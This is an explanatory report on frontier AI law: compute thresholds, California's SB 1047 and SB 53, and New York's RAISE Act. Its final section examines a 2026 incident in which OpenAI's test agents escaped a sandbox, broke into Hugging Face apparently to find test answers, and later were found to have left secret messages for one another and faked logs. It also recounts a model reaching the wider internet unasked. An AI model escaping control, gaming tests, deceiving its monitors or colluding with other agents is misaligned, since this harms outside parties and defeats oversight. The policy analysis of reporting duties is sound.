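# Legal and policy expertise for governing frontier AI

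## Frontier AI and the areas of law that reach it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, counted seven such models in May 2026, each from a different company, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's DeepSeek. Governments have begun to write laws for these models because a system that can find a bug in a program might also help someone break into a power grid. Writing these laws and making them effective takes several kinds of legal and policy expertise, most of it much older than AI.

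In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) described frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The word "could" matters because the duties they proposed, such as a risk assessment before release, have to bind a developer before anyone knows what the model can do. It also makes the definition vague, and they conceded that it was too imprecise for a regulator to use.

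### Why frontier models are hard to regulate

Developers train a model on a large amount of data and then test it to find out what it can do. Its average error falls smoothly as they use more computing power, but a particular skill can appear late and suddenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic before larger versions jumped well above chance. Some researchers reply that such jumps come from pass-or-fail scoring and that a finer measure would show steady improvement. They may be right, but legislators often care about whether a model passes or fails, such as whether its instructions for making a nerve agent work. Testing before release does not settle what a model can do, because users keep finding prompts and tools that bring out abilities its developer did not know about.

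Harm can also arise before release. Most proposals for AI law apply once a developer makes a model available to outsiders. *Future frontiers for research in law and AI* (O'Keefe, Maas and Tay, 2025) points out that internal deployment, a company's own use of a model before release, may also carry substantial risks. Thieves can also copy an unreleased model, and no regulator can recall a stolen copy. Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023. Anderljung and colleagues recount that people had posted it on several websites within a week.

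Having only a few developers makes frontier AI easier to regulate in some ways. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) note in *Mapping AI Policy* that a concentrated industry gives a regulator fewer companies to watch, and that those companies can better afford to comply. They also report the worry that such companies lobby well and end up steering their regulators. A worse problem is that the developers hold the evidence. An official can easily see whether a company submitted a model for review. It is much harder to tell whether the company's internal practices match its public promises, because the official must rely on whistleblowers, audits and investigations, which are more expensive and provide less information.

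### How a compute threshold works

A statute on frontier AI needs a test for which models it covers. Nobody can measure a model's danger directly, so legislators have mostly relied on training compute. This is the total number of calculations, known as floating-point operations (FLOP), performed to train a model. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law applies. It is 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros) in California and 10^25 in the European Union.

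A developer planning a training run knows roughly how many chips it will use and for how long, so it can estimate the total number of operations in advance. For example, 100,000 chips each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. If the estimate exceeds the legal threshold, the developer knows before it starts that the law's duties will apply, and an official can check the figure afterwards.

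The legal effect of crossing a compute threshold varies by jurisdiction. Under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, training compute alone determines whether a model is a frontier model, and the strictest duties apply to "large" developers, identified by a second test of $500 million in revenue. In the EU, crossing 10^25 only creates a presumption that a model poses "systemic risk", which the developer can try to rebut. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The same model can have two compute totals, because estimates usually cover only the final run of the main training stage, while the EU's AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

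*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives six largely practical reasons for using compute as a threshold. Compute roughly tracks what a model can do, and nobody can train a model without it. It is also an objective number that a developer can estimate before training and a regulator can verify afterward. Training runs above a high threshold cost millions of dollars, so the threshold spares universities and small firms.

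The weakness of compute thresholds is that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that a definition built on stacked proxies can drift away from its purpose. Better algorithms are the obvious way for that to happen. By one estimate, they contribute the equivalent of a doubling of compute every nine months. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations to train in late 2023 would take about 6 × 10^24 three years later, which is below both the European and American thresholds. Techniques that developers apply after the main training run can improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and sometimes more than a twentyfold increase would. Newer "reasoning" models also do much of their computation while answering a question, and a measure of training compute doesn't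 count it.

Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, finds no strong technical basis for the current compute thresholds. When the Biden administration first used 10^26 operations as a threshold in 2023, no model on the market had reached it. The first to do so, xAI's Grok 3, was released in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A law meant for a handful of models would then cover hundreds, but it would miss a small model that gets its skills from a large one. Maldonado wants a federal body to maintain a definition based on capabilities.

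This is a good argument against a fixed number, but a weaker one against using compute as a first filter. Capability tests require a finished model, so developers cannot use them before training to find out whether the law will apply. Defenders of thresholds have asked for little more than a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with some way of updating the figure.

### Bills, statutes, rules and commitments

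Who can update the figure depends on the kind of text that contains it. A bill is a proposal before a legislature and binds no one. Curl and Rozenshtein report that state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. A bill becomes a statute when a legislature passes it and a governor or president signs it. Courts enforce statutes, and changing one ordinarily takes another statute.

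Government agencies write rules under powers that statutes give them, and these rules are more detailed than the statutes. An agency can revise a rule faster than a legislature can amend a statute, and it usually has more specialists. But a rule cannot override the statute, and companies have more grounds to challenge a rule in court than a statute. Many regimes therefore put a general definition in the statute and a technical one in a rule that the agency keeps current. American presidents can also direct agencies by executive order, which is quick to issue but easy to revoke. Biden's 2023 order contained the original 10^26 threshold, and Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

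A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company makes without legal compulsion, like the safety promises that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies. No agency can fine a company merely for breaking one, but it may still have legal effects. A court might hold that a public promise of security testing creates a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against harming others. A company that advertises a safety policy it does not follow could also face a claim for false advertising. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* presents these as possible outcomes rather than established law.

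### The question each area of law answers

Suppose a company in California trains a model above the threshold, and a year later a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. Eight areas of law and policy bear on the case.

Regulation determines what the company had to do beforehand. It may have had to test whether the model could aid such an attack, or to publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits severe risks. Such duties suit irreversible harms, but someone must foresee the harm to write the duty. Standards define what counts as fulfilling these duties well. If a statute requires "adequate" testing, someone still has to specify which tests to run and how often. For the EU's AI Act, a code of practice and technical standards are meant to provide much of that detail.

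Liability law determines who pays after harm occurs. The hospital might sue the developer, the firm that built a product on the model, or the criminal, if it can find him. In a negligence case, it would have to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care; under strict liability, the defendant pays however careful it was. A traditional principle puts the cost on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply, but Curl and Rozenshtein show that this may not settle who should pay. In their example, an AI system gives false medical advice. The developer, the company that deployed the system, the platform that spread the advice and the user who trusted it could each have prevented the harm at some cost, and reasonable people will disagree about whose cost was lowest. The injured party bears the loss until the case ends.

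Constitutional law determines which government may act and how far it may go. Courts can strike down state laws that burden trade between states too heavily (the dormant Commerce Clause), which limits California's power over a company with customers in every state. Free speech protections are another limit. In *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety*, Arbel, Copus and colleagues (2024) ask whether an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model would count as a "taking" of property, for which the government would owe compensation.

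Administrative law determines who enforces the duties, and with what staff and powers. An agency needs statutory authority, a budget, and people who understand the technology. Without them, a requirement may go unenforced. American courts have recently made statutory authority harder to establish. Judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and they expect clear words from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political weight. An agency with a vague instruction to keep AI safe would therefore have a weak legal basis for its rules.

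The remaining areas matter most when the problem crosses a border or involves several developers. Trade and national security law determines which chips, models and services may be exported, and to whom. It can be the only legal tool available if the criminal is in a country whose courts will not help. Competition law limits what rivals may agree to do. If the frontier developers, alarmed by the hospital attack, promised one another to delay their next models, they might be breaking antitrust law. International law governs what states can bind one another to do, but such commitments are of limited use unless each state can check that the others comply.

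### What the experts do

Knowledge of any of these areas has different uses. One is working out what a government can already do under existing law. In February 2026, for example, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), an independent think tank, published a commentary on what the US government can and can't do to Anthropic under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that gives the president powers over industry.

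Drafting is the job of turning an aim into words that hostile lawyers will read closely. LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* describes it as turning "vague wish lists into concrete text". California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, shows how a conjunction can change a bill's scope. The May 2024 version covered a model that used more than 10^26 operations *or* could be expected to perform as well as one that had in 2024, so that the bill wouldn't miss capable models that were cheap to train. The final version covered a model that used more than 10^26 operations *and* cost over $100 million to train, to avoid catching harmless models once computing got cheaper. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), a handbook for people who write or interpret such texts, starts from the premise that no single definition of AI is correct, and that each choice of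 definition affects a law's scope, its enforcement and the authority of institutions.

Designing institutions means deciding which body will apply the text, whom it can hire and what documents it can demand. Negotiating means winning support for the text from people who would prefer a different one. SB 1047's definition, for example, changed after critics said the bill would stifle innovation. Writing policy briefs, which ask a named decision-maker for a specific action, is partly negotiating and partly drafting. Enforcing means finding violations and proving them. Curl and Rozenshtein draw on a finding from criminology that the certainty of getting caught deters far more than the severity of the punishment. A drafter who has never enforced anything could easily miss that and fight for a bigger fine instead of more money for inspectors.

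### How researchers have divided the field

More than 20 legal scholars, policy experts and AI safety specialists met in San Francisco in August 2023 to discuss what law could contribute. Eight legal scholars published the resulting agenda, *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety*, in the online publication Lawfare in March 2024. It lists ten background questions, such as whether a regulator should regulate the engineer, the company or the system, and 54 more under 11 areas of law, from international law to tax. These include familiar questions, such as how tort law should assign liability when an AI system with no human user causes harm, and less familiar ones, such as how governments should tax developers to get a desirable pace of development.

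Arbel and colleagues also argue that lawyers have a natural starting point, because making an AI system do what its developers want is a version of the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interests instead of their own. The comparison is useful, but the law's usual remedies assume an agent with money or liberty to lose, and the agenda leaves open whether AI systems should face liability at all. They call the list preliminary and the product of a small group at a single meeting.

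LawAI divides its work mostly by jurisdiction. Its *Research* page lists three teams with seven workstreams. The United States law team covers institutions and procedures, law and compute, and liability and insurance. The EU team covers the AI Act and a German AI safety and security institute. The third team, Legal Frontiers, covers questions no legislature has addressed yet, with workstreams on AI agents and the rule of law and on international regulatory institutions. Dividing the work this way makes sense because a lawyer who knows how the European Commission amends a threshold may know nothing about committee deadlines in the California legislature.

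Curl and Rozenshtein start by sorting AI harms into six groups: disinformation, bias, privacy and surveillance, economic harm, security threats and psychological harm. They then list seven design factors, including whether to prevent a harm or respond to it and whether anyone can enforce the rule, and seven kinds of actor, from chip designers to end users. Laws on frontier models mainly address security threats and target the model developer, with chipmakers and cloud companies further upstream. Upstream measures are less precise, since a company denied chips loses the good uses along with the bad. A rule for the firm that deploys a model can target a single use, but somebody has to monitor that use. Curl and Rozenshtein say they take no specific policy position, but they recommend strengthening defences over restricting capabilities where possible.

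This last scheme is probably the most useful for a legislator, because "AI law" covers so many unrelated things. Journalists have described both Colorado's AI Act of 2024 and California's SB 53 as landmark AI legislation, but Colorado's act, as passed, concerns discrimination by automated decision systems, while SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk from frontier models. A state that copied one law would not address the problem covered by the other.

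## California's frontier AI law, from SB 1047 to SB 53

California needed two attempts to pass a statute on frontier models. State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Both bills concern the same kind of disaster and use the same compute threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, whereas SB 53 requires them to publish how they manage the risk and to follow the practices they describe.

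### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 covered models that passed both its compute threshold and its $100 million cost test. It also covered a modified version of such a model if someone had spent $10 million or more on it, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI disasters*. The bill was meant to prevent severe harms, which Fortune (2024) summarised as mass casualties or property damage above $500 million.

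SB 1047 would have required developers to have a safety protocol, cybersecurity safeguards and the ability to shut a model down completely before they began training it. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep the results, and make reasonable efforts to put safeguards in place. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. It would also have required them to hire an outside auditor, and required companies that rent out large computing clusters to find out whether a customer meant to train a covered model. This account comes from *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis that staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for legislators about to vote on the later bill.

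SB 1047 centred on a duty of care. Earlier versions had required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, and Wiener softened this to "reasonable care" in August 2024. Under the new standard, developers would be judged on their conduct rather than on the model's safety, which they may be unable to assure when users keep discovering new abilities after release. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* defines reasonable care as the care a reasonable person would have taken in that situation, and says that the quality of a developer's safety protocol and its investigation of risks would count as evidence. A developer that tested thoroughly and still missed something might therefore have complied. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* relays a press report that many of the August changes followed suggestions from Anthropic.

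The August amendments also changed who would enforce the law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* describes an early version that would have created a Frontier Model Division to review developers' annual certifications and advise the attorney general on violations. Wiener removed the division and left enforcement to the attorney general, but kept a Board of Frontier Models that could update the bill's scope and set auditing standards. If a model caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the compute used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence. Some supporters of the original bill thought these changes had ruined it, and one advocacy group, writing in Tech Policy Press, blamed the tech lobby for weakening it.

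### The opposition and the veto

The argument for the bill was mostly about timing. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor, warned in a statement released by Senator Scott Wiener's office that catastrophic threats from AI "may materialize quickly". If he is right, a state that waits for evidence of harm before acting will act only after the harm has occurred.

The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, counted 165 companies and organisations that registered opposition to the bill. OpenAI also criticised it, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024). In a coalition letter, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) objected that cloud companies would have to collect personal data and predict what their customers intended to do, which might drive those customers to foreign providers.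 The coalition also called the bill vague, reading its definition of "critical harms" as broad enough to include automated phishing campaigns alongside weapons of mass destruction.

American courts routinely apply "reasonable care" to surgeons and lorry drivers, which somewhat weakens the objection that the standard is vague. But courts can judge surgeons against a long record of competent practice. No comparable record existed for testing whether a language model could help build a biological weapon, so a developer could reasonably worry that a jury would invent the standard after a disaster.

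SB 1047 passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. He objected in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He added that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted any such law to be based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

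These reasons don't fit together very well. If small models are dangerous, the law should cover more developers, but if the setting matters most, it should regulate hospitals and power companies that use AI and mostly leave developers alone. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, attacked the second idea, arguing that once someone has built an unsafe system, a rule about its permitted uses is very hard to enforce on the people who have it. In the veto message, Newsom still agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and he rejected the argument that the state had no role.

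### What the working group recommended

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to provide the empirical analysis he had asked for. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025.

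The report endorsed no bill, but it changed what the two sides were arguing about. Developers know far more than anyone else about what their models can do, and the group compared the situation to that of the tobacco industry, which hid its knowledge that smoking causes cancer. If legislators lack the evidence to justify strict safety rules, they can start by requiring developers to disclose the evidence they hold. This gave Wiener an answer to the veto. A disclosure law requires less proof of danger than a law that forbids releasing a model, and it produces information that a stricter law would need later. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of SB 53, called this "evidence-generating policy" in the San Francisco Public Press.

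Much of the group's advice went into SB 53. The group wanted developers to publish their safety practices and the results of their risk assessments before release, and the bill requires large developers to publish versions of both. The group also suggested combining mandatory incident reports from developers with voluntary reports from users, so the bill lets members of the public report incidents too. The group observed that a dangerous act, such as releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy, may not break any law. SB 53's whistleblower protections therefore cover certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" even if nothing illegal has happened.

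SB 53 departs from the report in three ways. The group considered third-party risk assessment essential because developers alone cannot fully understand a technology this new, but SB 53 only requires large developers to disclose how they use outside assessors. The group also wanted lawmakers to be able to update a threshold quickly or replace it with a different measure, while SB 53 provides for yearly advice to the legislature. Finally, SB 53 uses a revenue test, although the group cautioned against defining the law's scope by company size. A small firm can build a dangerous model, and a revenue test can catch a huge company from another industry that is only trying out AI.

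### How SB 53 changed between July and September 2025

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and amended it on 8 July, three weeks after the report came out. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the bill on 16 July in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which includes a marked-up text, and again on 11 September. Comparing the two analyses shows how the bill changed.

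| | Text of 8 July | After committee amendments of 16 July | Text of 5 September, later enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers above 10^26 operations | The same, with revenue over $100 million | The same, with revenue over $500 million |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney general | Attorney general | Office of Emergency Services |
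| Who can change the law's scope | Attorney general, by regulation | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |
| Independent audits | None | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | Left blank | $10 million | $1 million |

The July amendments mostly strengthened the bill, and their origins are fairly clear. The committee's staff proposed audits because the working group had called for outside assessment, and delayed them to 2030 to give an auditing industry time to develop. They added the $100 million revenue threshold to spare startups, citing a figure that Anthropic had used in its transparency proposal that month. The lower casualty number probably came from the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who asked Wiener during a hearing where the figure of 100 came from. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, later told the San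 Francisco Public Press, "We had to pick a number." The newspaper dates the reduction to 5 September, but the July mark-up already contains it.

The September amendments are harder to trace. The Assembly's appropriations committee, which decides in private whether bills go forward, released a weaker version of the bill on 29 August. A longer set of edits followed a week later. Mebust said that the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions, that Anthropic had provided technical assistance, and that Wiener had talked with TechNet, a trade group. When the newspaper asked who had requested particular changes, Wiener's staff said they were "unable to answer these questions".

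The letters in the committee analyses help fill this gap. In July the California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade groups, objected to three parts of the bill that were gone by September: the attorney general's power to redefine the law's scope, the counting of contractors as employees in the whistleblower rules, and the words "in specific detail" in the requirement to describe safety measures. The coalition also wanted developers to be able to use the model cards they already publish in place of a new report, which the final text allows. In September it was still asking for 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, and for clearer limits on a developer's responsibility for models that other companies had modified.

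The $500 million revenue threshold doesn't fit this pattern. The September analysis lists it among the changes made to address opposition concerns, but the Chamber's coalition had asked for a law based on a model's risk, regardless of the developer's size. The coalition quoted Newsom's veto message in support. His complaint that SB 1047 missed small, specialised models applies at least as well to SB 53, which kept the compute threshold and added a revenue test, yet he signed it. The most likely explanation is that he cared more about the burden on developers than the law's scope, though he didn't say so in writing.

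There was a practical argument for moving incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. The July analysis had already questioned whether the attorney general was the right official to respond to an imminent threat. Woodside and others were more worried about another change, which exempted developers from reporting most thefts of a model unless someone was hurt.

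The final law cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million but raised the maximum for minor violations, so reports that legislators cut the fines by a factor of ten are somewhat misleading. Under the July version, only a company that knowingly created a serious danger for a second time faced the $10 million fine. The fine for a late document would have been at most $10,000, and a first-time violator would have had 30 days to fix the problem. The final law removed these tiers and the grace period, and it allows a penalty of up to $1 million for any violation, depending on severity.

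The Assembly passed the bill by 57 votes to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate by 29 to 8 the next day. Anthropic was the only major developer to support it publicly.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The San Francisco Public Press counted five Bay Area companies above both of its thresholds: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Their duties all depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

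- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The second of these covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without human oversight. The July text had covered a model that could "assist in a cyberattack", and the Chamber's coalition objected that ordinary software can do that. Under the final text, an attack in which a criminal directs a model step by step to shut down a hospital's computers probably falls outside the definition, however many people die.

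SB 53, reproduced unofficially in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), imposes its heaviest duties on large frontier developers. Each must write, implement, comply with and publish a safety framework (a "frontier AI framework" in the statute). The framework must explain how the developer approaches ten subjects, including the capability thresholds it uses, its security for unreleased models, and the risks from using its models internally. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

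A large developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises the developer's catastrophic risk assessments and the involvement of outside evaluators. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The July version of the bill would have required it to publish these assessments.

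Frontier developers with lower revenue have lighter duties. Their transparency reports need to include only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also report it within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds are exempt.

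Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under the act. The whistleblower rules, by contrast, bind frontier developers of every size, and an employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. These rules protect only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so they don't cover an outside tester who finds a problem.

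From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly anonymised figures on incidents, the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports, and the Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to change SB 53's definitions. CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups that was also in SB 1047, cannot start until the legislature funds it. The act overrides city and county rules on the same subject, and does not apply where federal law preempts it.

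### Whether published promises amount to a safety standard

SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety. According to the committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A developer could comply with this part of the law by publishing and following a framework that allows it to release almost anything. Under SB 1047, a court could have found the same developer's precautions unreasonable.

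Supporters reply that the framework becomes binding once a company publishes it, unlike the voluntary promises developers had made before. Anthropic argued in its letter of support that, without a law, competition would give companies growing reasons to weaken their safety programmes. The September text strengthened the July version by adding "comply with" to the duty to write and publish a framework, and by making a company's failure to comply with its own framework a separate violation.

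That is a gain, but it protects a promise only while the developer keeps it in its framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to delay any model that passes a certain test for biological weapons knowledge. If a model passes when a rival is about to release something similar, the developer can rewrite the framework, release the model, and publish the new wording with a justification within 30 days of the change. The justification may embarrass the developer, but the act does not require it to be a good one.

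Companies also have an incentive to be vague, because breaking a precise commitment can lead to a $1 million penalty, while a promise to "take appropriate measures" almost certainly won't. The audit clause that Wiener dropped in September would have helped by requiring auditors to identify any part of a framework too unclear for anyone to judge compliance. Unlike SB 1047, the act also gives officials no right to see what a company has redacted from its published framework. The attorney general would have to find breaches through whistleblowers, incident reports or an ordinary investigation.

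Critics have overstated the objection that the act's $1 million penalty is too small. The penalty is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that can owe it, and a far smaller share for Google, but it punishes failures to publish, report, tell the truth or follow the framework. The San Francisco Public Press divided it by 50 deaths to get $20,000 a life, which treats it as compensation for deaths. Victims remain free to sue under existing law. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, presents the lack of new liability for harms as a feature of the bill.

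So the reply is a partial answer to the criticism. SB 53 makes it harder for a careful company to secretly become careless, but it does very little about a company that is openly careless, apart from giving journalists, customers and future legislators material they can cite.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. That version set a minimum standard by barring large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. It gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, including events that showed an increased risk of critical harm even if nobody had been hurt. State officials could read most of what a developer redacted from its published safety plan. Penalties went up to $10 million for a first violation and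 $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the amendments brought it close to SB 53. New York adopted California's compute threshold, its $500 million revenue test and its requirement to publish a framework. The amendments also removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

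New York kept an office for frontier AI and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, both of which California lacks. The office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, an experienced regulator of banks and insurers. California instead gave its reports to a disaster agency and its advisory role to a department that oversees the state's own IT projects. The largest developers do business in both states, so once the New York act is in force, California's 15-day deadline will matter very little to them for incidents that both laws cover.

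## The Hugging Face breach and the limits of reporting laws

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, could hack into computers. It had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, and ran the test in a sandbox, an environment meant to have no internet access. AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps without supervision) built on the models escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to attack another company, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its agents were responsible.

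SB 53 had been in force for six months. A watchdog group had already accused OpenAI in February of breaking it over the release of a coding model, and OpenAI denied the accusation (Fortune, 2026). The breach raised the harder question of whether a developer has to tell the state when its own model attacks someone but nobody gets hurt.

### Whether SB 53 required a report

SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline applies only to critical safety incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed four kinds of event that qualify, three of which require actual harm.

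Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights is a reportable incident. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Modifying or stealing them also counts, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents were looking for test answers, and the breach injured nobody.

Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts, but the breach caused far less harm than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

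The obvious description of the July breach is loss of control of a frontier model, but under SB 53, loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

The remaining type of reportable incident, deception, does not require an injury. A developer must report a model that uses "deceptive techniques" to get around the developer's own controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Within weeks of the breach, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined these conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary for LawAI, and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

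They were unsure whether the agents had deceived anyone. The agents might only have used every available means to solve the task, and nothing public in July showed whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation which found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local (2026). Faking a log is deception by almost any definition, so this condition now looks much easier to meet.

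The exception for evaluations is narrower than some press coverage suggested. KQED wrote that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the statute excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking. A case from April, which KQED also described, shows where the exception might apply. A researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from a closed system and send a message back. Mythos did so, and then worked out a way to reach the wider internet, which the researcher probably hadn't asked for.

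Arnold and Llerena thought increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest condition to satisfy. Most improvements in a model's abilities raise the possible consequences of its actions, and an intrusion with limited financial damage is far from mass injury. The breach arguably met the condition, though, because it involved two of SB 53's three routes to catastrophe: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. It wasn't catastrophic in scale, but this part of the definition requires evidence of greater risk, not the harm itself. A careful company could have concluded that it had to report, but one that preferred not to could also have defended its choice.

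The state thought no report was due. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". METR had not published its findings about the logs at that point. The office's reading of the law does not bind a court, but a developer that follows it runs little legal risk. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 at all.

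New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident identically, so the same argument could arise there. Arnold and Llerena object to the definition's structure as much as its wording. A company often can't tell whether a model deceived it, or whether an event points to greater danger, without a thorough investigation. Yet the duty to report depends on the answers to these questions, which reporting is supposed to help officials find.

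### The amendment of September 2025

The injury requirement for loss of control probably decided the outcome, and it seems to date from the last round of amendments to SB 53. The committee's staff listed the changes that narrowed the bill to address opposition concerns, including one that limited some categories of critical safety incident "to those that actually result in harm". The staff did not name the categories, but the final text adds death or injury as a condition only in the rules on model weights and on loss of control. Without that condition, the rule on loss of control would have fitted the breach almost exactly, and OpenAI would have had to report it to the state by about 5 August. The rule on weights would still not have covered it.

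The amendment had a reasonable justification. "Loss of control" has no settled meaning, and agents often misbehave during testing. OpenAI later told the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in tests. A broad rule might have required a report each time, even for trivial events. But these reports are short, and the state would have learned from frequent reports that something was wrong. The state is now suing partly to get that information.

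A report on the breach would have revealed little by itself. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The public would have seen none of this, because the act exempts these reports from California's public records law. OpenAI volunteered far more, but it set the terms. It let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, study the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Those are among the questions Arnold and Llerena want answered.

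Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their systems gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. SB 53 did not cover these events either, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report an event if it is unexpected, shows advanced abilities in a dangerous field or exposes a security failure, even if it hurts no one. They would also give an agency power to refine this list and demand details afterwards.

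### Whether SB 1047 would have covered the breach

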